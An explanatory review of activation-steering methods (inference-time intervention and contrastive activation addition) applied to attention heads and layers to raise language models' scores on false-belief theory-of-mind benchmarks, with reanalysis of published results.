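# Steering attention heads to improve theory-of-mind performance in language models: evidence and risks

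## False-belief tests, attention heads and how steering works

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, often with short stories about a character who holds a mistaken belief, and researchers now give similar stories to large language models. In research on these models, the term usually means performance on such tests. Researchers disagree about whether that performance amounts to the ability itself.

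Some researchers try to raise the scores with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. One version adds the vector to a few attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Nearly all the steering experiments on theory of mind use open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

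### One story in two versions

The false-belief test is the standard measure of theory of mind. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard, and the child hearing the story has to show where Maxi will look. A child who points to the green cupboard knows where the chocolate is but doesn't take into account that Maxi didn't see it being moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

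Anyone who always names the original place will pass this test, so test designers write a second version of the story in which the character watches the move. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark built around such pairs. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap, so she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. In the false-belief version, she does not see it and still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. The question and the pitcher's actual contents are the same in both versions, and only one sentence, about whether Noor sees the swap, differs.

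Gandhi and colleagues wrote a causal template with slots for a character's desire, perception, belief and action, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the team built 25 conditions from each copy, for a total of 5,000 items. "Forward belief" items ask what the character believes, given what they saw. "Forward action" items ask what the character will do next, which requires inferring the belief from what they saw and then the action from that belief. "Backward belief" items show the character's action and ask what they must have believed. In some control items the event is irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play, to detect models that react to any event at all.

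### TB, FB and Both

TB is the share of true-belief items that a model answers correctly, and FB is the share of false-belief items it answers correctly. Both is the share of story pairs for which it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores Noor's belief and always reports the facts scores 1 on TB and 0 on FB, while a model that always answers with the original milk scores 0 on TB and 1 on FB, so each scores 0 on Both.

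The three scores constrain one another. A model fails a share 1 − TB of the true-belief items and a share 1 − FB of the false-belief items. Even if no pair contains two failures, the failures spoil at most (1 − TB) + (1 − FB) of the pairs, which gives a floor:

Both ≥ TB + FB − 1

If the Both score in a published row is below that floor, the row contains an error or its scores come from different sets of items. Both also cannot exceed the smaller of TB and FB.

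The same numbers also show how often the model treats the two versions alike. The sum TB + FB counts each fully correct pair twice and each half-correct pair once, so that

exactly-one-right share = TB + FB − 2 × Both

When the two versions of a story have opposite correct answers, a model that gets exactly one right has chosen the same option both times, unless one of its replies was unusable. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who steered two 7-billion-parameter models on BigToM, report that the unsteered Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.95 on true belief, 0.33 on false belief and 0.31 on both together in the forward-belief task. Given the first two scores, the third must be at least 0.28, so the figures are consistent. The model got exactly one version right in 0.95 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.66 of pairs, nearly always the true-belief version. These results fit a model that usually reports what is actually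 in the pitcher, whatever the character believes, better than one that grasps false beliefs a third of the time.

A rise in FB alone proves little, as an invented case with 100 pairs shows.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 25 | 25 |
| Only true-belief version right | 65 | 35 |
| Only false-belief version right | 5 | 35 |
| Neither right | 5 | 5 |
| TB | 0.90 | 0.60 |
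| FB | 0.30 | 0.60 |

False-belief accuracy (FB) has doubled, but the share of pairs with both answers right (Both) is still 0.25, and the share with exactly one right is still 0.70. On 30 pairs, the model has only switched from naming the almond milk in both items to naming the oat milk in both. Anyone who looked only at the false-belief items would mistake this for a large improvement.

A rise in Both is better evidence, but it can also have more than one cause. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single score, and it answers "oat" whenever the score is above zero. The score is −0.2 when Noor misses the swap and −1.0 when she sees it, so the model answers "almond" both times. Adding 0.5 to each score gives 0.3 and −0.5, which makes both answers right. Adding 1.5 instead gives 1.3 and 0.5, and the model answers "oat" both times. The gap between the two scores is always 0.8. The smaller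 addition raises Both only because the model already separated the two stories and a bias towards the facts hid this. The larger addition replaces that bias with the opposite one.

### What an attention head puts out

A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this stream. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a model of 7 billion parameters can have about a thousand heads in total. Each head maps the stream into a much smaller space, compares the current position with earlier ones, and outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. A head at the end of the question about Noor can therefore pick up information from the sentence about whether she was looking.

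An output projection then maps the small vector back to the full width of the stream and adds it in. Steering at the level of heads enters just before this step. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, with the layer index left out of the symbols inside the sum, an edited attention layer computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ ( Attₕ(Pₕ xₗ) + α σₕ θₕ )

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Pₕ is the map into the space of head h, Attₕ is the operation that gathers information from other positions, and Qₕ is the output projection. Steering adds the term α σₕ θₕ, where θₕ is a direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. The term is zero for heads outside the chosen set.

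Because Qₕ is a linear map, adding a fixed vector before it has the same effect as adding another fixed vector to the residual stream after it. The same vector is added whether or not Noor saw the swap, so the edit contains no information about the particular story. Any difference between the two answers must come from what the model has computed about the two texts and from how later layers respond to the added vector.

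### Inference-time intervention

The method behind the formula comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), a 2023 paper about truthfulness by Li, Patel and colleagues. ITI starts with labelled examples. For beliefs, Zhu and colleagues join a BigToM story to a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", run the model on the text, and store every head's output at the last token. Each text has one label for whether the statement is true from the protagonist's perspective, given what Noor can know, and another for whether it is true from the omniscient perspective of a reader who knows everything in the story. The oat-milk statement is true on the first label and false on the second if Noor missed the swap, but false on both if she saw it.

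The experimenter next trains a probe for each head, a small classifier that predicts a label from that head's output alone. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies the output by a weight vector, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The experimenter ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples and keeps the best K. High accuracy shows that a head's output contains information about the label in a simple form, but a steering experiment is needed to test whether the model uses that information when it answers.

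Each chosen head then needs a direction, θ. Zhu and colleagues used the probe's weight vector, while Li and colleagues by default used the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false examples. As the model generates its answer, the procedure adds α·σ·θ to each chosen head's output at every new token. Here α sets the strength of the push, and σ scales it to the head's normal variation, so that one value of α can serve for heads whose outputs differ in size.

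A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a head outputs (1.0, −0.4) and θ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With σ = 0.5 and α = 2, the added vector is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), so the new output is (1.6, 0.4). The projection on θ rises from 1.0 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.28 to 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.28, an increase of exactly α·σ. At right angles to θ, along (0.8, −0.6), the output measures 1.04 before and after, so the edit preserves whatever the head encodes in that direction. If the same head outputs (0.2, −0.9) for the other version of the story, its projection on θ rises from −0.60 to 0.40. The two versions are therefore 0.88 apart along θ both before and after the edit, as with the leans towards "oat" above.

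Li and colleagues tested ITI on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. On Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could avoid falsehoods by declining every question. The paper reports a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. On LLaMA-7B, a prompt with a few worked examples did better alone than ITI alone.

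ITI has done worse on some later models. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline and measured, among other things, how often a model gives the correct TruthfulQA option its highest probability. ITI raised that figure from 28.52% to 32.80% on Llama2-7B-Chat, but lowered it from 38.56% to 36.71% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.21% to 24.48% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These results deserve some caution, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method well. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the drops come from grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Their own results suggest that the choice of heads matters at least as much. REAL replaces ITI's linear probes with a more complex way of ranking heads, and the 48 heads it picks hardly overlap with ITI's 48. It then scales the push by each head's rank score. With the same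 kind of average-difference directions as ITI, it raises the Qwen model's figure to 44.43%.

The number of heads steered also affects performance. In one sweep on Llama2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads, ITI scored highest, at 31.44%, when it steered about ten. Steering all of them gave 17.82%, far below the unsteered model. Performance also peaks at a moderate steering strength and falls steeply beyond it.

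### What "training-free" covers

Papers often describe such methods as training-free. This is accurate in one sense, because the model's weights stay the same and removing the added vector restores the original behaviour. But the distinction between steering a model and modifying it is not sharp, since Li and colleagues point out that one can build the shift permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its output.

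Steering methods still learn from data. ITI needs labelled examples to fit its probes, and more to choose K and α by trying a range of values. For their belief experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained probes on a portion of BigToM that excluded the test stories, with separate probes for the belief, action and backward questions. REAL trains a small neural network for every head, which takes about 50 seconds per head, or about 14 hours for 1,024 heads if they are trained one at a time. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) presents a related technique that adjusts the probabilities of a model's answers and transfers to new benchmarks without retraining, but its probe must first be trained on 8,400 to 10,000 labelled questions.

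This affects what counts as a fair comparison. Someone who has a few hundred labelled belief stories could put some of them in the prompt or fine-tune on them, and showing that a steered model beats the unsteered one doesn't show that it beats those alternatives. It also matters how much the test examples differ from those used for fitting. If directions are fitted on some BigToM stories and tested on others, the test stories are new but their template is not. Methods that edit the residual stream of a whole layer, such as contrastive activation addition (CAA), raise the same issue.

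### Unsteered models in 2026

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Their 192 items, twelve stories in sixteen versions each, come from a set that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees this in some versions and not in others. The model completes either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the location with the higher probability counts as its answer. The other variants change the order in which the text mentions the two places, so that a model gains no advantage by always repeating the first or the last one. People answered 83% of the false-belief items correctly.

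Larger models did better on the false-belief items and worse on the true-belief ones. The verb in the question also mattered a great deal. "Thinks" improved performance on false beliefs and reduced it on true ones, while "goes to get" did the opposite. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at the end of its pre-training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report FB and TB for each form of the question, so the floor and ceiling derived above give the range in which Both must lie.

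| OLMo 2 model | Question form | FB | TB | Possible range of Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | goes to get | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.02–0.25 |
| 1B | thinks | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.04–0.29 |
| 7B | goes to get | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 7B | thinks | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.25–0.56 |
| 13B | goes to get | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.44–0.54 |
| 13B | thinks | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.13–0.19 |
| 32B | goes to get | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58–0.75 |
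| 32B | thinks | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.33–0.35 |

Random guessing between two answers would give a Both score of 0.25. The 13-billion-parameter model, which has a false-belief score of 94%, scores below 0.25 on Both when the question contains "thinks", because in most cases it names the original place whether or not the character saw the move. Its Both score is at least twice as high when the question asks where the character goes. The paper's own "strict" score requires correct answers to both forms of the question, not both versions of the story.

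Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary usage. Speakers who know that something is true tend to say that Alex "knows" it, so "Alex thinks" often suggests that Alex is wrong. A model that has learned this pattern will favour the object's old location. To test this explanation, they computed the average difference in activity between "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the items, leaving out the story under test each time, and added it to whole layers of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. In the layers where steering worked best, adding this "think vector" to "goes to get" questions raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" questions had the opposite effect. So a vector that represents one verb can raise a real model's false-belief score while lowering its true-belief score, much as in the invented table.

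Instruction tuning and training for step-by-step reasoning, both applied after pre-training, raised overall accuracy. Instruction tuning reduced the dependence on the verb, but reasoning training increased it. The test may understate how well reasoning models perform in normal use, because it measures the probability of the next words without letting the model reason before it answers.

None of the 17 models is a leading commercial model. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues list GPT-4's scores (March 2023 version) on forward belief as 0.99 for TB, 0.98 for FB and 0.97 for Both. That left little room for improvement on this question even then, and other studies from 2023 and 2024 found that large proprietary models performed about as well as older children and adults on related tests. Researchers still dispute what such scores mean.

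Contamination is a concern because the Maxi story and its successor, the Sally and Anne story, appear in so many textbooks and papers that a model can memorize the outline and the answer. Gandhi and colleagues wanted new stories for this reason, but their benchmark has been public since 2023, and newer models may have been trained on it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could search the OLMo models' training data and found none of the 192 items, so those models could not have recalled the exact text. They may still have learned the general plot, in which someone leaves, an object moves and the right answer is the old place. The larger models' low true-belief scores are what we would expect if they had.

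The other common objection is that models are sensitive to wording. Tomer Ullman in 2023, and Natalie Shapira and colleagues in 2024, made small changes to standard stories and found that models failed questions they had previously answered correctly. Sceptics read this as a sign of surface matching. One such change puts the object in a transparent container, but Gandhi and colleagues point out that GPT-4 made fewer errors on this version once the story said the character could see through the container. Part of the failure therefore concerned what is visible rather than what people believe. Wording affects humans too. Adults find the true-belief items in Trott's set somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, and verbs like "thinks" shift their answers in the same direction as the models', though much less. For this reason, Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not rule out that the models reason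 about beliefs. They would credit a model with such reasoning only if its accuracy did not depend on what the character saw, a demanding standard that the human data do not quite meet.

The models in the same comparison table are also worse at predicting what a character will do than at stating what the character believes. An early Claude model from Anthropic answers 82% of false-belief items correctly when asked about the character's belief, and 28% when asked about the character's next action. The figures are 69% and 19% for GPT-3.5, and 98% and 81% for GPT-4. A model that had worked out Noor's belief and could use it should have little trouble predicting that she will serve the drink. These are old models, and the gap may have narrowed since. Multiple-choice stories also don't test whether a model working alongside Noor could notice, without a prompt, that she has missed the swap and decide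 whether to tell her.

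## Steering belief directions in text stories

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran the first full experiment with belief directions in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They applied inference-time intervention (ITI) to Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Both models have 7 billion parameters, and their low starting scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes today's leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes to a test can still disrupt their performance.

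### What the probes could read

Each probe text pairs a BigToM story with a statement about either the old or the new state of things. The story about Noor and the milk gives four combinations.

| Noor sees the swap | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor | True for the omniscient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk (new state) | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk (old state) | no | no |
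| no | almond milk (new state) | no | yes |
| no | oat milk (old state) | yes | no |

Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. For the top heads, Zhu and colleagues averaged probe accuracy over 100 random splits of the data into training and validation sets. The probe on the best head predicted the omniscient label with 97.8% accuracy, and the ten best all exceeded 97%. For the protagonist's label, the best probe reached 78.3%, and most did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The ten best heads for the protagonist are all in layer 10, and the ten best for the omniscient reader are in layers 13 to 15.

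Part of this gap comes from the labels. The omniscient label depends only on the statement, because the pitcher holds almond milk whether or not Noor saw the swap. In most of the stories that the paper prints, the event also makes something worse, as when a monkey eats the mangoes, a net tears or flowers wilt. A probe could therefore do well on the omniscient label just by detecting statements about damage. That shortcut fails for the protagonist's label, because each statement is labeled true for Noor in one version of the story and false in the other.

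The harder label also has a natural threshold at 75% accuracy. Suppose a head encodes, along separate directions, whether Noor noticed the swap and whether the statement is about the new state. The statement is true for her if she noticed and it is about the new state, or if she didn't notice and it is about the old one. If the four rows of the table are drawn as the corners of a square, the two rows that are true for Noor sit at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. A linear probe using only these two facts can therefore classify at most three of the four rows correctly.

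Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the baseline in their significance tests, and all ten of their best protagonist heads beat it. Those heads therefore seem to encode some combination of the two facts, which is closer to a belief than either fact alone. The evidence is thin, though, because the best head beats the baseline by about three points, and the team corrected for ten comparisons although it had picked the ten heads from 1,024. The 100 splits also reuse the same stories, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 256 units scored higher, but it can combine the two facts itself, so its score is weaker evidence of what the head has computed.

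The team also trained a joint probe that sorts each text into one of the four rows. It computes softmax(xW + b), where x is the head's output, W has one column of weights for each row, and softmax turns the four results into probabilities. The best head reached 79.0%, against 25% for guessing. The joint probe could succeed even if the head encoded only the two separate facts and did not represent belief, although the task looks harder than predicting the protagonist's label. The four combinations of those facts can be drawn as the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. The direction with the largest effect in steering came from the probe's column for the last row, in which the statement is true for the character and false for the reader.

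Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later supported the general finding in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. They probed models of different sizes, using control tasks to rule out spurious explanations, and found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning. But according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, those representations also shift when the prompt's wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter, whereas the omniscient perspective stays fairly stable.

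### Which directions changed the answers

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads with the best probes. They tried several combinations of K, the number of heads, and α, the steering strength. For Mistral they chose K = 16, about 1.6% of the model's 1,024 heads, because it gave the steadiest results. The search they show used the same task as their main results. If it also used the same stories, the reported gains are somewhat overstated.

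They compared four directions:

- **Random:** an arbitrary direction in the output space of the chosen heads.
- **+ protagonist:** towards "this statement is true for the character".
- **− oracle:** away from "this statement is true for the omniscient reader", whom the paper calls the oracle.
- **Joint:** towards "true for the character and false for the reader".

The table gives the results on Forward Belief, a task in which the model must say what a character believes. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. Invalid answers, which the grading program could not read, count as wrong.

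| Model and direction | TB | FB | Both | Exactly one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Mistral, + protagonist | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, − oracle | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Mistral, joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
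| DeepSeek, random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek, + protagonist | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek, − oracle | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek, joint | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

In Mistral, only the − oracle and joint directions make a real difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that steering towards the protagonist's belief does nothing because the model's strong signals about the facts overpower it. A simpler explanation lies in the table of labels. Of the two rows that are true for Noor, one is about almond milk and the other about oat milk, so a direction that stands for "true for Noor" doesn't favour either answer. But every statement that is false for the omniscient reader is about the old state, so steering away from what is true for the reader favours the old state. The joint direction does the same and also points towards stories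 in which the character missed the change.

If this explanation is right, adding the joint direction should make a model more likely to answer as if the character had missed the event, even in stories where she saw it. That would raise FB and lower TB, which is what happened in both models.

Steering affected the pairs differently in the two models. Mistral's Both score rose from 0.31 to 0.58, and the share of pairs with exactly one right answer fell from 0.66 to 0.35. In most of the pairs that changed, the steered model gives a different, correct answer to each version. For comparison, unsteered GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 on Both.

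DeepSeek gained almost as much on false beliefs, from 0.47 to 0.74, but its Both score rose by only 0.01. The share of pairs with exactly one version right rose from 0.46 to 0.61. Pairs with only the false-belief version right rose from 0.10 to 0.36, while pairs with only the true-belief version right fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Most of the false-belief gain therefore came from answers shifting towards the old state. DeepSeek's Both score was slightly higher with a random direction than with the joint one.

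### What changed in individual answers

The paper's appendix lists every Forward Belief answer, across 100 story pairs, that steering along the joint direction changed from wrong to right or vice versa. Counting them shows that some of Mistral's gain has little to do with beliefs.

Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's false-belief answers and made no correct ones wrong. Of the 33 unsteered answers, 17 gave the wrong belief, 13 gave the right belief under the wrong letter, and three stated only that the character didn't know or was unaware. In one story, a fisherman named Kofi doesn't notice an approaching storm. Option a is that he believes the weather is perfect for sailing, and option b is that he believes a storm is coming. The unsteered model answered "b) Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing (but he is wrong)". This describes his false belief correctly, but the grading program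 marked it wrong because of the letter. Counting the 13 mislabelled answers as correct would reduce the number of corrections from 33 to 20.

Steering also caused ten of Mistral's correct true-belief answers to be marked wrong. In six, the model attributed the outdated belief to the character. In the other four, it replied with a bare "a" followed by unrelated text, and "a" was the right letter in three of those, including Noor's story. The grading program rejected these replies, although it accepted a bare "a)" from DeepSeek. Formatting therefore also explains some of the fall in TB.

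Steering may sometimes make the model answer as if it had been asked what the character believed earlier. At least nine of Mistral's 33 corrected answers mention a time, such as "before the power outage" or "at the time of asking", and so do some of the true-belief answers that steering made wrong. In one true-belief story, Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai, but the steered model replies that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, adding "(initially)". Answering with the earlier belief would be right in a false-belief story but wrong in a true-belief story.

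The lists also let us distinguish a pull towards the old state from a pull towards a particular letter. The next table counts the changed answers by the option they changed to. It leaves out Mistral's four answers that were only a letter, and it counts an answer without a letter under the option whose text it repeats.

| Model | Old state, option a | Old state, option b | New state, option a | New state, option b |
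|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 45 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Mistral's changes were all towards the old state and were split evenly between the letters. In DeepSeek, 56 of the 59 changes were from b to a. When option a described the new state, so that a preference for a conflicted with a shift towards the old state, 11 answers changed to a and only three changed to b. The joint direction seems to have shifted DeepSeek's preference for a letter at least as much as its treatment of beliefs.

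A preference for one answer letter can also distort the Both score. The lists include the true-belief and false-belief versions of sixteen stories, and in each story the correct answer has the same letter in both versions. If this holds for the whole test and the letters are evenly balanced, a model that always answered "a" would get both versions right for about half the stories, and so score about 0.5 on Both without reading them. Mistral's gain doesn't seem to come from such a preference, because 18 of its corrected answers are "a" and 15 are "b".

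The strongest evidence that the gain depends on the stories is that steering moved Mistral's answers to the old state more often in false-belief items, where that answer is correct, than in true-belief items, where it is wrong. Of the 67 false-belief items Mistral got wrong before steering, 33 (49%) moved to the old state, compared with six (6%) of the 95 true-belief items it had got right. Without the 13 mislabelled answers, the false-belief figure is still 20 out of 54 (37%). Because the added vector is constant, this difference must come from the texts, which differ in the sentence about what the character noticed and in the order of the options. This fits the idea that Mistral already distinguished the two versions but a bias towards the facts hid the distinction. DeepSeek shows a weaker contrast, with 32 of 53 wrong answers moving to the old state in false-belief items and 16 of 73 right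 answers doing so in true-belief items, and its preference for "a" makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Predicting actions and reasoning backwards

Zhu and colleagues tested the same models on BigToM's action and backward questions. In terms of probability, Forward Action requires the model to work out

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ_b P(b | percept) · P(action | b, desire)

where b ranges over the beliefs the character might hold. Backward Belief leaves out whether the character noticed the event, so the model has to reason from her action to her belief:

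P(b | action, desire) ∝ P(action | b, desire) · Σ_s P(s) · P(b | s)

Here s stands for whether the character saw the event, and P(s) is a guess because the story doesn't say. In one example, an octopus opens an oyster that turns out to be empty, and the diver Mei then goes down to collect the oyster. The intended answer is that Mei believes it contains a pearl. People find this task hard too. Gandhi and colleagues measured human accuracy at 82% on true-belief items and 72% on false-belief items, and they attributed the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had learned.

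For each task, Zhu and colleagues first steered along the joint direction from that task's own probes. They also tested transfer by applying the Forward Belief directions unchanged to the other two tasks. Each cell below gives TB / FB / Both.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Task's own direction | Direction from Forward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Forward Action | 0.92 / 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.88 / 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.90 / 0.40 / 0.33 |
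| Mistral, Backward Belief | 0.91 / 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.38 / 0.22 |
| DeepSeek, Forward Action | 0.77 / 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.60 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, Backward Belief | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.28 |

The transferred directions do about as well on Forward Action as the ones fitted to it. FB rises by around ten points in both models with little loss in TB. Both rises by six or seven points, much less than Mistral's 27-point gain on Forward Belief, and the models still get only one answer right in about two-thirds of pairs. The gap between stating a belief and predicting an action from it therefore remains.

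DeepSeek's gains are also hard to tell from noise. In the two sets of results, steering in random directions gave it FB scores of 0.47 and 0.42 on Forward Action, against 0.48 without steering. On Backward Belief, it gave Both scores of 0.26 and 0.32. Steering unrelated to beliefs can evidently change scores by about six points. Mistral's scores changed by no more than three points under random steering, so its results deserve more weight.

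On Backward Belief, the transferred direction mostly replaced false-belief errors with true-belief errors. Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.38 on false-belief items but fell from 0.91 to 0.73 on true-belief items, so it answered slightly fewer items correctly overall. The share of pairs with both versions right rose by six points, but the share with neither right also rose, from 0.03 to 0.11.

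The task's own direction raised the Both score much further, to 0.41, close to GPT-4's 0.40. But the steered Mistral got both versions wrong in 36% of pairs, compared with 1% for GPT-4. Invalid answers could explain this, as could a strong preference for one letter if the correct letters match across versions on this task too. The appendix lists individual answers only for Forward Belief, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

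Zhu and colleagues take the transfer results as a sign that the directions represent beliefs in general, because a head that does well in one task tends to do well in the others and the directions are similar. They also used gradients to trace which words in a story most affect a head's projection onto the joint direction. The most influential passages described the character's desire and first action, the event, and whether the character noticed it, which are the facts a reader would need to work out the belief. But in all three tasks, the correct answer to a false-belief item fits the state before the event, so a general push towards that old state would also transfer. Mistral's losses on the true-belief items of Backward Belief suggest that such a push is at least part of what transferred.

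### Transfer to ToMi

The team also tried ToMi, a 2019 benchmark whose stories follow a different template. In one story, Evelyn and Owen enter a cellar where a belt lies in a bathtub. Evelyn leaves, Owen moves the belt to an envelope, and the test-taker must predict where Evelyn will look for the belt. The stories include irrelevant sentences, such as one about a person who loves apples, and some questions ask what one character thinks another believes.

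Zhu and colleagues applied the BigToM heads and directions to Mistral without refitting them. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while steering in a random direction left it at 63.3%. Heads that separated beliefs well in BigToM also tended to do so in ToMi, with probe accuracies correlated at 0.86. The directions were only moderately similar across the two datasets, less so than between BigToM tasks. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the phrasing GPT-4 produced for BigToM.

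Accuracy on all ToMi questions rose much less, from 66.0% to 67.9%. The 7.2-point gain on false-belief questions would account for all of this 1.9-point rise if those questions made up about 26% of the set. If they made up more, the model got worse at the rest. The paper gives no separate score for ToMi's true-belief questions, so readers can't calculate a Both score. Gandhi and colleagues also criticise ToMi for often leaving unclear what a character perceives and for testing memory along with reasoning about beliefs.

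### Unrelated tasks and stronger pushes

Steering towards the joint direction had almost no effect on Mistral's performance in four general tests: answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI).

| Mistral-7B | MMLU | CoLA | MRPC | QNLI |
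|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.5 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Random direction | 57.6 | 70.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| Joint direction | 57.7 | 71.1 | 58.9 | 63.0 |

These results make broad damage to the model unlikely at the steering strength the team used, but they are weaker evidence against narrower damage. Steering towards outdated states should do the most harm when a text describes a change that the reader has to track. None of the four tests focuses on this, but the true-belief items do, and Mistral's score on them fell by ten points.

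As Zhu and colleagues increased α, the steering strength, Mistral's false-belief accuracy kept rising, but its true-belief accuracy fell slightly, partly because more of its replies were invalid, either vague or in the wrong format. They also tracked the probabilities of the two answer letters on one false-belief question and found that strong enough steering reversed which letter was more likely.

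The experiment does not show whether steering works better than a good prompt. Zhu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, although Gandhi and colleagues had reported that one example helped every model they tested. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on the false-belief items of Forward Action rose from 81% to 98%.

Steering reduces performance on true-belief items because it adds the same vector to every input. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a more selective method. A small probe first classifies whether the question calls for world knowledge or a belief, and the method then amplifies only the matching heads. This could keep belief steering from affecting ordinary factual questions. It would probably not protect the true-belief stories, because the question about Noor is the same whether or not she saw the swap.

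## Steering whole layers instead of heads

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2, adds a single vector to the residual stream of a whole layer. Unlike inference-time intervention (ITI), it doesn't require a probe for every attention head or a rule for choosing among the heads. Bortoletto and colleagues say they were the first to use CAA to improve theory-of-mind performance, and they report much larger gains on BigToM than with ITI.

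### How CAA builds its vector

CAA starts from triplets, each with a prompt p, a positive completion c₊ and a negative completion c₋. Here the prompt is a story, such as the one in which Noor misses the milk swap. The positive completion states the belief she would hold, and the negative one states the other belief. The model reads the story once with each completion, and the experimenter records the activation aₗ at layer l both times. The steering vector is the average difference over the whole set D:

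vₗ = (1/|D|) Σ [ aₗ(p, c₊) − aₗ(p, c₋) ]

While the model answers, the procedure adds α·vₗ to that layer's activation at every position after the prompt. A strength of α = 1 shifts the activation by the average difference between wrong and right completions, in the direction of the right ones. For example, if two triplets give differences of (2, −1) and (0, 3), the vector is (1, 1), and a strength of 1.5 adds (1.5, 1.5) at each position. Bortoletto and colleagues used strengths of 1 to 2.

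Llama-2-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so ITI requires 5,120 probes, while CAA requires only 80 vectors. With CAA, the experimenter still needs labelled completions and has to search for a good layer and steering strength.

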